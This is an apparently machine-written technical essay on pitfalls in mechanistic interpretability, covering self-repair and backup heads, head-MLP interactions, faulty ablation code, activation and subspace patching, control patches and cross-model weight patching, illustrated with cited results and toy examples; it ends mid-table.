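Self-repair can hide a loss even with normalisation held fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backups for the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, and in 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported what they called the Hydra effect. As Khemais summarises it, ablating an attention layer makes later layers change their behaviour and compensate. Rushing and Nanda point out that this study covered one dataset and removed entire layers, so they tested single heads on general text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

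$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3.

They resampled the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time over a million tokens of its training data and repeated the test on models of other sizes and families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so the correct logit rose when the head was removed. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, there was no clear relation between the size of the direct effect and the damage from ablation. No fixed correction, such as adding back 70% to every score, would therefore work. (These experiments used resample ablation, so self-repair isn't peculiar to zeroing.)

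Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation. Another part comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and these neurons subtract 0.4 in response. If we remove the head, the neurons stop subtracting 0.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6 even though no backup has taken over. If we doubled the head, the neurons would probably subtract more, which would make amplification look weak too.

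True backups are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a minimal case in which a logit contribution equals

$$q + (1 - q)\,a_b$$

where $q$ is the output of the primary component and $a_b$ the output of its backup. When the primary is intact, $q = 1$ and the sum is 1 whatever the backup does. We can multiply the backup's output by any factor without changing the result, and its gradient is zero, exactly as for an irrelevant component. If $a_b = 1$, scaling the primary by any $\lambda$ also leaves the sum at $\lambda + (1 - \lambda) = 1$. Both components then look useless when we scale them separately, but removing both takes away the whole contribution.

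GPT-2 small comes close to this. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was helping to preserve the answer.

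The paper finds backup heads by measuring each head's effect with the primary heads (the name movers) present and again with them removed, then ranking heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model alone. Reusing the normalisation divisors from the intact run raised the figure to 98%, so normalisation had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them. As a control, the authors removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

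This evidence is strongest for GPT-2 small. Khemais cites the paper as showing the effect on nine models, but only GPT-2 small has documented backups to check against. On the other eight, the paper tested whether heads chosen by its method helped to complete a circuit of induction heads. These heads did better than random ones on all eight models, but better than each model's next induction heads on only five. Across twelve tests of different mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

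Self-repair makes the score misleading only if we read it as the component's contribution in the intact model. An engineer who wants to remove a head should include self-repair in the measurement, because it will also occur in the edited model. To measure the head's contribution before the edit, we can freeze later components at their outputs from the intact model, or remove likely backup components together with the head.

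### Interaction between a head and the next MLP

Repair is one way in which a later component can respond to an edit, but the response can also add to the damage. Theorem 3 in Khemais's paper gives an exact expression for this response in the nearest case, that of a head and the MLP in the same layer. Let $r$ be the residual stream just after attention, $\eta$ the part of the head's output that the edit removes, and $g$ the normalisation and MLP taken together. If components were independent, the MLP would still add $g(r)$ after we edited the head. It actually adds $g(r - \eta)$. The difference is

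$$\Delta = (I - Q)\big[g(r - \eta) - g(r)\big] = (I - Q)\big[-Dg(r)\,\eta - R\big], \qquad \lVert R \rVert \le \Lambda\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2$$

The projection $Q$ removes the part of the MLP's own output that we also ablate, and $Q = 0$ if we ablate none of it. $Dg(r)$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $r$, $R$ is the remainder, and $\Lambda$ bounds how sharply $g$ curves. The theorem holds for any $\eta$, so it covers scaling a head's output $h$ by $\lambda$, where $\eta = (1 - \lambda)h$.

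Suppose the residual stream is a single number, equal to 3 after attention, and the head contributed 1 of that. The MLP then adds the square of its input (ignoring normalisation), so the stream ends at 3 + 9 = 12. Without the head, it ends at 2 + 4 = 6. The independent prediction is 2 + 9 = 11, so the interaction is −5, made up of a slope term of −6 and a remainder of +1. If we halve the head's output instead of removing it, the slope term halves to −3 and the remainder falls to a quarter of its size, +0.25, giving an interaction of −2.75.

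Only the remainder is second order, although Khemais describes the whole interaction that way when stating the theorem. The slope term shrinks no faster than the edit, so gentle scaling doesn't eliminate the interaction. In the example, the MLP accounts for most of the effect however close $\lambda$ is to 1. If we edit only the MLP, $\eta$ is zero and so is the interaction, but the prediction is guaranteed to be exact only if no further layer follows.

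Khemais tested the independent model on the small key-lookup networks described earlier. For each of five trained networks, Khemais used a patching search to pick out a few important components, then ablated every possible combination of them, 39 in all. The ablations removed a few directions from each component's weights rather than multiplying the weights by a number. Khemais measured the interaction magnitude, which is the largest gap in logits between the independent prediction and the edited network's output, and the agreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.83.

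That correlation is not very impressive, because some negative relation is almost guaranteed: the interaction magnitude is the size of the prediction's worst error, and the agreement rate depends on how often errors change the answer. We also can't obtain the interaction magnitude without running the edited network, which already shows what the edit does. The correlation was still −0.81 for combinations of several components that the original analysis didn't use, so it doesn't depend on single-component edits, for which the measured gap is zero by construction.

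A practical rule would need a threshold below which the independent model is safe to use. The first 14 combinations seemed to show one. The model adequately described every combination with an interaction below 6.78 logits and failed on every one above 9.95, with none in between. Khemais then held this rule fixed and applied it to all 39 combinations. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell between the two values. Three of the original 14 changed sides when measured again on new inputs. Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept only the claim about rank.

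One of these networks shows that single edits can predict joint ones badly, so the only reliable test of a joint edit is to run it. Ablating one head made the network wrongly decode the key on 93% of format A prompts, which give the key directly, while it still answered 96% of the coded format B prompts correctly. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its layer reversed this. The network then answered 99.7% of format A prompts correctly and failed to decode on 98% of format B prompts. Interaction may have contributed to the reversal but isn't needed to explain it. The joint edit shifted the scores for both formats by 6.3 logits on average, more than the 4.2 logits between their midpoint and zero. A shift of that size can change which format the network still answers correctly, even if the components are independent.

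### Errors in code and measurement

All of this assumes that the experimenter edited the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that edited the wrong values. Each head in GPT-2 small supplies 64 of the 768 numbers that enter its layer's output matrix, but the faulty code zeroed 64 of the numbers that come out. Each output number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed a small part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

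Huang used a copying task to compare this with the correct method, which is to zero the head's 64 numbers before the output matrix. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. A head's effect is the resulting fall in the natural log of the right word's probability. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

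The same mistake is easy to make with weights. A head's share of the output matrix is a block of rows in the notation used above, but a block of columns in Khemais's notation. In GPT-2 small the matrix is square, so scaling the wrong 64 rows or columns raises no error. Huang's code includes tests that catch this mistake in activation edits. They check that the edit changes only the chosen head's activations and that removing it restores the original output exactly. A good test for a weight edit is to scale the head's activation by the same factor and confirm that the logits match.

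The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its first choice or its accuracy. Huang also used an arithmetic task, adding two numbers up to 20, on which the model scored 0%, so accuracy could not fall any further. The log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, can still change in both cases.

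With the correct edit and the better measure, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five. The average drops were 0.029 and 0.051, and no set in either group reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. So these heads affect the copying task more than most.

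The experiment doesn't establish that these five heads are specific to copying. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.139 nats more than on arithmetic. The drop on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the drop on copying, even though the model can't do arithmetic at all. Random sets of heads showed a difference of at least 0.139 often enough to give p = 0.078. In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. General disruption is a plausible explanation, because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage spreads to every later layer. The difference was clear in DistilGPT2 (0.492, p = 0.001), so the models may differ, or arithmetic may have been a poor control. Huang didn't run mean or resample ablation, so the experiment can't separate either explanation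 from the off-distribution effect of zeroing the heads.

### Scaling in steps

Scaling weights by several factors $\lambda$ tests additivity and also helps check the result at $\lambda = 0$. If the curve is smooth through $\lambda = 1$, the result at zero is less likely to be an accident of that one value. Pharmacologists use the same reasoning when they test whether a larger dose has a larger effect.

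Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on eight models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of four architectures. Their prompts ask, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. The measure is how much more the model leans towards choosing a person when the culturally associated identity is among the options. In each model they picked two or three heads whose attention from the identity to the item distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They then scaled the part of each head's output that depends on this attention:

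$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}} - o_{\text{KO}})$$

Here $o_{\text{normal}}$ is the head's usual output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ is its output with that attention blocked. This scales the head's output, not its weights, and the reference point is the blocked output instead of zero. The table shows the percentage change in the measure for four of the models.

| $\alpha$ | Mistral, tuned | Nemo, base | Llama, tuned | Llama, base |
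|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | −17 | −16 | −14 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −11 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8 | +4 | +2 | +9 |
| 3 | +9 | +3 | −2 | +2 |

The effect grew with every increase in $\alpha$ in four of the eight models. In two it levelled off or dipped slightly at the top, and in both versions of Llama it fell substantially between 2 and 3. Even the well-behaved curves are far from straight. If the tuned Mistral model responded linearly, a loss of 23% at $\alpha = 0$ would imply a gain of 23% at 2 and 46% at 3, but the measured gains were 8% and 9%. The result at zero would therefore have been a poor guide to the effect of amplification. (The measure itself contains a logarithm of a sum, which may account for some of the curvature.)

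Strong amplification also had side effects. When the four tuned models wrote out their answers, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raised their accuracy on the cultural questions by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It lowered their accuracy on neutral questions, where either person would do, by at most 1.0 point. With $\alpha$ at 5, the gains were 2.2 to 4.2 points and the losses were 1.9 to 5.0. The neutral questions serve as a control because they show when the edit is no longer specific to culture.

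A monotone curve does not rule out most of the errors described above. Over a small enough range around $\lambda = 1$, almost any component with some effect will give a steadily rising or falling line, including one that only disrupts the network in general. In the two-entry stream from earlier, let $\lambda$ multiply the second entry and measure the first after normalisation. At factors of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the first entry falls steadily through 1.00, 0.83, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.24, although the scaled component never writes to it. A flat curve does not show that a component is irrelevant either, since a primary component with a perfect backup also gives one. The curve is more informative if the experimenter also runs it on matched random heads. Floro and Benedetto did so for the complete block, where none of 400 random sets came close to the chosen heads, but not for factors between 0 and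 1 or above 1.

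## How activation patching misleads

Activation patching inserts a value the model computed itself, so it avoids the arbitrary values that make zero ablation hard to interpret. It can still mislead because the choice of second prompt determines what the patch can detect, and because the inserted value may not fit the other activations in the run that receives it.

### What the two prompts share

A component that contributes the same on both prompts has a patch score of zero. Every pair of prompts therefore misses some components, but experimenters can choose which ones by choosing the pair. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses two kinds of pair for this purpose. The prompts give a few examples of three-word patterns and leave the last pattern unfinished. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the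 second.

Suppose an ABA prompt ends with "cup tree" and an ABB prompt ends with "tree cup", so the answer to both is "cup". Copying a head's output from the first prompt to the second has no effect if the head only carries the word "cup", but makes the model answer "tree" if the head carries the ABA rule. The other kind of pair keeps the rule fixed and swaps the two words, so patching identifies the heads that retrieve the answer.

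Patching with either kind of pair cannot detect a head that does the same work under both rules. Wessel lists this as a limitation and suggests that it explains a shortfall in the results. Copying the chosen heads' activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%, short of the 99% the model reaches when given ten examples. Undetected heads may well explain the gap, but the patch also left every MLP and most token positions unchanged, which could explain it too.

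### Noise instead of a second prompt

Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings instead of using a second prompt. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They restored the activations of five adjacent MLPs of GPT-2 XL at a time, at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which fits the view that MLPs in this region recall the fact, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

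One possible reason is that the two corruptions remove different information. Noise can destroy the information that the subject is a landmark, while replacement only changes which landmark it is. Patching a component that responds to landmarks in general could then have an effect with noise but not with replacement.

Another possible reason is that noise disrupts the network. Its standard deviation was three times that of the embeddings, so the early layers received vectors very unlike those of real words. Zhang and Nanda found what they call tentative evidence for this on the John and Mary task. Head L0H10 of GPT-2 small normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model. After they added noise to the second "John", this attention largely disappeared, and restoring the head's clean output appeared to make the model perform worse.

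The first cause probably explains some of the disagreement on this task. With probability as the measure, noise detected one of the two main duplicate-token heads and replacement detected neither. Noise removes the repeated name that these heads respond to, but replacement swaps in "Mary", which leaves a repeated name in the prompt.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacement rather than noise because the corrupted prompt still resembles ordinary text. They do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in the model GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. In 2026, however, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the closest replacement hid induction heads that a less similar prompt revealed.

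### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of scoring a patch. They prefer the logit difference to the probability of the correct answer, partly because probability can miss components that harm performance. Suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, which gives "Mary" a probability of 0.018. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 0.119, a gain of about 0.10. A head that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.002, a loss of less than 0.02. The two heads have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference, but the harmful one hardly changes the probability because it is already close to zero. When they corrupted prompts by replacing names, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name-mover heads by logit difference but only one by probability.

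Counting changed answers can hide a patch's effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, point out that a patch can consistently remove half of the logit difference while changing almost none of the model's answers. Patching three such components together would change most of the answers.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

When we copy a name-mover head's clean output into the corrupted run, the head adds a vector for "Mary" to a residual stream in which most other components support "John". The vector and the rest of the stream each occur on some ordinary prompt, but they may not occur together on any ordinary prompt.

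*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching can produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. Mixing coordinates this way always gives a natural value only if the natural values fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a patched head, the two "coordinates" are the head's output and the rest of the residual stream. A box would mean that every output the head can produce could occur with every state of the rest of the stream, which is implausible because both depend on the same prompt.

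Grant and colleagues measured how far three common techniques move activations from their natural values. The first adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The third patches a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find directions that have the desired effect on the output when patched. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. The researchers did not measure patches of whole heads, so the size of the divergence there is unknown.

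Divergence is harmless in directions that later layers ignore, but it becomes a problem when it activates parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small example with two kinds of class A input and two kinds of class B input. Three ReLU units read a four-number activation, and the network assigns the input to class A if their sum is positive. The patch adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

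| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

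The patch moves both B inputs into class A. For the first kind of B, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the change of class doesn't show that the patch supplied what normally makes an input an A. A patch may also cause errors that appear only when the context changes. When Grant and colleagues add a further layer and a context signal, the network still classifies the same patched input as A while the signal is weak. At a signal strength of 1, it assigns the input to a third class, which it would not do for any natural input at that strength.

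As a remedy, they suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point among the natural A activations and their averages. In the example, this cancels the change of class, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. The result is weaker evidence than that, because both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as A even though it is the average of the two natural A activations. The correction also cancels the effect on the second kind of B, which ran through unit 1, a unit the network normally uses for class A. This type of correction can therefore remove legitimate effects along with spurious ones.

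When using distributed alignment search (DAS), experimenters can penalise directions that produce unnatural activations. On a synthetic task, this reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Patching a whole head involves no trained directions, but experimenters can choose more similar prompts. It also helps to check whether the patch activates later neurons that stay off on ordinary prompts.

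### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

A patch can also mislead when nothing unnatural happens, because its effect depends on the state of the other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, which carries information around every component as well as through it. Later layers combine a component's output nonlinearly with the information that bypassed it, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Khemais describes this as the activation counterpart of the interaction between an edited head and the MLP that follows it.

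Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising score the "pure" indirect effect and assign the interaction to the noising score, but neither score isolates the effect of a head. Denoising keeps the rest of the network in its corrupted state and noising keeps it in its clean state, so both scores depend on the state of the rest of the network. If we exchange the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the two experiments also exchange roles. For the name-mover head L9H9, the interaction is −2.281 under either labelling, but after the exchange it becomes part of the other score.

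The paper cites an example from epidemiology that shows why such an effect may not exist. In one study, alcohol consumption promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and protected against it in older people, so an average over both groups would not describe the effect in either.

The sign of the interaction partly indicates what a head does. It is negative for the name movers and most of their backups, which matter less when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt. It is positive for the heads that detect the repeated name, which do almost nothing when restored alone. The two negative name movers also have a positive interaction, with denoising scores of about −0.8 and −1.6.

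It is harder to tell which other components are responsible. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers and have negative interactions, so we might expect them to become more important once the name movers are corrupted. We can test this by corrupting heads $A$ and $B$ separately and then together:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

This cross-interaction is the change in $A$'s noising effect when $B$ is corrupted. When $B$ was the whole group of name movers, it was at most 0.02 in size for three of the four heads, so they weren't acting as backups for that group. L10H2 did behave like a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction with the network as a whole was only −0.07. L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

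The practical remedy is to patch in both directions and then jointly patch components that seem likely to depend on each other. Testing every combination is infeasible because even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups can have interactions that don't appear in any pair.

Using similar prompts reduces the interaction but doesn't guarantee that it is negligible. Vig and colleagues found that the two directions nearly agreed in their data and assumed that there was no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this agreement to prompts that differed in a single pronoun. Yet on a gender-bias task taken from the same work, their own rankings of heads by noising and denoising had a correlation of only 0.603. (Many heads have almost no effect on the task, and noise in their ranks may account for part of this.)

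### Patching a single direction

A feature may occupy only one direction in a component's activation. To test this, researchers replace the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector $v$ and leave the rest as it was:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{rec}} + \left(v^{\top}h^{\text{don}} - v^{\top}h^{\text{rec}}\right)v$$

Makelov and colleagues show that patching an activation along one direction can have a large effect even if the component along that direction plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the donor prompt and −1 on the receiver, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both prompts, and later layers add twice its value to the output. Patching the whole activation changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Patching only along the direction (1, 1) changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which adds 2 to the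 output.

If we now patch only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the donor and receiver differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output rises by 2 because the second coordinate is now 1. The patch used the prompts' difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

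Researchers found a real case in GPT-2 small by swapping "John" and "Mary" in the first clause of the prompt. The correct answer stays the same, but the network represents the order of the names and uses it to direct the name movers, so a patch that reverses this signal should make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

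| Replaced part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly improves the model's performance, yet one direction within it appears to carry nearly half of the signal. Most of that effect disappears when we remove the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Removing that part would have made no difference if it were irrelevant. The residual stream direction passed the corresponding test, with a fall of 127.5%. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because their hidden layer is so wide. In GPT-2 small, the hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, and the output matrix maps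 a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. A search that optimizes only for the effect on the output can therefore find many directions that include a disconnected part.

The same mechanism affects weight edits. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, the kind Meng and colleagues used to change facts. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain an earlier observation that such edits work whether or not the edited weights store the fact. It also means a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact.

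Wu and colleagues, who helped to develop DAS, replied in 2024 that explanations that seem perfectly good can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the reported cases partly to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

A toy network from the original paper gives the first objection some support. An input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Either the third coordinate or the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ can account for this output. The activation along $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$ and its weight in the output is $\sqrt{2}$, which again gives $x$, while the directions at right angles to $v$ contribute nothing in total. With the original axes, the third coordinate looks like the true carrier of the signal and $v$ looks like an illusion, but if we rotated the axes so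 that $v$ became one of them, $v$ would look like the true carrier.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but answer that in a real model the rotation would have to mix two different components, the MLP's activation and the residual stream. I find this convincing if the question is which component carries the signal, because a rotation across components changes that question. The answer matters less to someone who only wants to control the output, because the patch controls the output either way.

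### When the patch removes the problem

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) raise a different objection. Their prompts contain worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", from which the model must infer that the question mark means addition. One example, such as "7 ? 2 = 5", contradicts the rest. The contradictory example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58, across two tasks, four models and different positions of that example in the prompt.

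Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the late heads that weigh the evidence badly when a prompt contains a contradiction. The natural patching experiment copies clean activations, from a prompt without the contradiction, into the run on the contradictory prompt. They argue that this misleads because patching an early head that registers the contradiction removes the conflict, leaving the later heads nothing to resolve. The early head then receives a high score even though it does no resolving. They did not run a patching experiment on the task to test this argument.

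If restoring the early head's clean output brings back the right answer, patching has correctly identified a head whose response to the contradictory example contributed to the error. The result misleads only readers who take it as a list of heads that resolve conflicts.

Jiao and colleagues use logit attribution instead. They multiply a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see how strongly it favours the correct rule over the contradictory one, and rank heads by how much this preference falls when the conflict appears. Apart from the final normalisation, this fall equals the result of a path patch that copies the head's clean output to the logits alone. The choice is therefore between measuring total and direct effects, and researchers who want direct effects can use path patching rather than switch to another method.

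Direct effects can also implicate the wrong heads. A late head may favour the contradictory rule only because it received bad information from the early heads, but its attribution falls just as far as if it had processed good information badly. In the paper, masking the early heads reduced the scores of the top late heads more than masking random heads did, which suggests that this happens to some extent. Path patching from the early heads into a late head would show how much of that head's score comes from them.

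Jiao and colleagues accept that logit attribution doesn't guarantee causal influence, so they also masked the late heads they had found. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, masking five to ten of them improved accuracy under conflict by a relative 8% to 10%. In the three larger models, the gain was always below 5%. Masking random heads lowered accuracy in every model, so the chosen heads seem to be harmful under conflict. However, the experiment doesn't show whether they create the error or relay it.

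### Control patches

A control patch repeats the experiment with one thing changed. Wessel uses two controls when copying activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The first uses a shuffled-token donor, which follows the same rule as the receiver but shares none of its words, so any remaining benefit can't depend on the particular words. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The accuracies below are percentages on prompts with one example, and "induction heads" are the group thought to extend the abstract rule.

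| Model and rule | No patch | Induction heads, matching donor | Induction heads, shuffled donor | All circuit heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 97.5 | 72.5 |

In Llama, the shuffled donor works as well as the matching one, so the induction heads seem to carry the rule independently of the words. In Gemma, the shuffled donor provides 69% of the benefit on ABA, which suggests that its induction heads also carry something about the words.

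Patching random heads lowered Gemma's accuracy by 7.5 and 10 points and raised Llama's by 7 and 6. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so some of this may be sampling error, but the results show that the unpatched run isn't always the right baseline. On Llama's ABA prompts, patching the induction heads raised accuracy by 23.5 points compared with no patch and by 16.5 compared with patching random heads. Wessel used the same number of random heads as induction heads but didn't match them by layer. Matching by layer would have been a stricter control because a patch in an early layer can affect more of the network.

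The patch may also supply the answer. The matching donor ends with the same words as the receiver, so heads that retrieve the answer may carry the word itself. Patching only those heads raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 67%. Wessel argues that pure answer copying would have raised it to 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples, but a patch could copy the answer imperfectly.

A harder test uses receiver prompts that contain only two words and no examples. Copying activations from an ABA donor made Gemma output the first word 56% of the time, and copying from an ABB donor made it output the second 73% of the time. The donor therefore determines the answer, but it could do so by supplying either the word or the rule. The shuffled donor can't supply the word because it doesn't contain the receiver's words. When Wessel patched only the induction heads from such a donor, accuracy on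 ABA rose from 1% to 23%, and that gain must come from the rule.

The size of an inserted vector needs a control as well. Wessel averaged each of 29 heads' outputs over prompts with ten examples, summed the averages and inserted the result into prompts with no examples. At its natural size, the vector raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA only to 2%. Accuracy reached 86% at 25 times that size, then fell to 21.5% at 100 times. A random vector as long as the successful one gave 0%, so length alone doesn't explain the success. This control can't show that the model ever produces such a large signal on ordinary text. But zeroing the retrieval heads cut the 86% to 13%, so even the oversized vector seems to work mainly through heads that the model normally uses for the task.

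## Copying weights between models

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, while weight scaling multiplies parameters by a constant. The methods therefore differ in both what they change and where the new values come from, so if they give different results for a head, either difference could be the cause. Weight patching helps separate these explanations because it changes parameters, as weight scaling does, but takes the new values from another trained model with the same architecture.

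For small changes, we can write down the effect of each combination. Let $F$ be the score, $h$ the component's output and $\theta$ its parameters.

| What changes | New value comes from another run or model | New value is $\lambda$ times the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Activation patching: $(h^{\text{don}} - h^{\text{rec}})^{\top}\,\partial F/\partial h$ | Output scaling: $(\lambda - 1)\,h^{\top}\,\partial F/\partial h$ |
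| Parameters | Weight patching: $(\theta^{\text{don}} - \theta^{\text{rec}})^{\top}\,\partial F/\partial\theta$ | Weight scaling: $(\lambda - 1)\,\theta^{\top}\,\partial F/\partial\theta$ |

The methods in the middle column measure a contrast, and those in the right column measure a level. Khemais compared activation patching with an edit to output matrices. Editing an output matrix is equivalent to editing the output, so the two methods disagree only because they choose different new values. Like activation patching, weight patching can miss important components, because any component with the same weights in both models scores zero.

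### What a copied component computes

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) combined the parameters of two models, a method it called model grafting. The method looks for a small subset of a fine-tuned model's parameters that preserves the fine-tuned performance when the rest come from the pretrained original. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the counterpart for activations, cross-model activation patching. Both models process the same prompt, and the experimenter copies a component's activation from one to the other. On an entity-tracking task, copying the outputs of a group of "value fetcher" heads from two fine-tuned models raised Llama-7B to their level of performance.

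That result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed those heads. A head's output can differ between two models because its own weights differ or because earlier layers give it different inputs. Write $f(x; \theta)$ for the output of a component with input $x$ and parameters $\theta$, with subscripts $b$ for the base model and $t$ for the tuned one. Cross-model activation patching changes the component's output by

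$$f(x_t;\theta_t) - f(x_b;\theta_b) = \underbrace{f(x_b;\theta_t) - f(x_b;\theta_b)}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{f(x_t;\theta_t) - f(x_b;\theta_t)}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

Patching the weights of a single component gives only the first part, because the layers before it still use the base model's weights. In the next table, each component multiplies its input by one weight.

| Input, base → tuned | Weight, base → tuned | Activation patch into base | Weight patch into base | Base weight into tuned |
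|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 | +4 | +4 | −4 |
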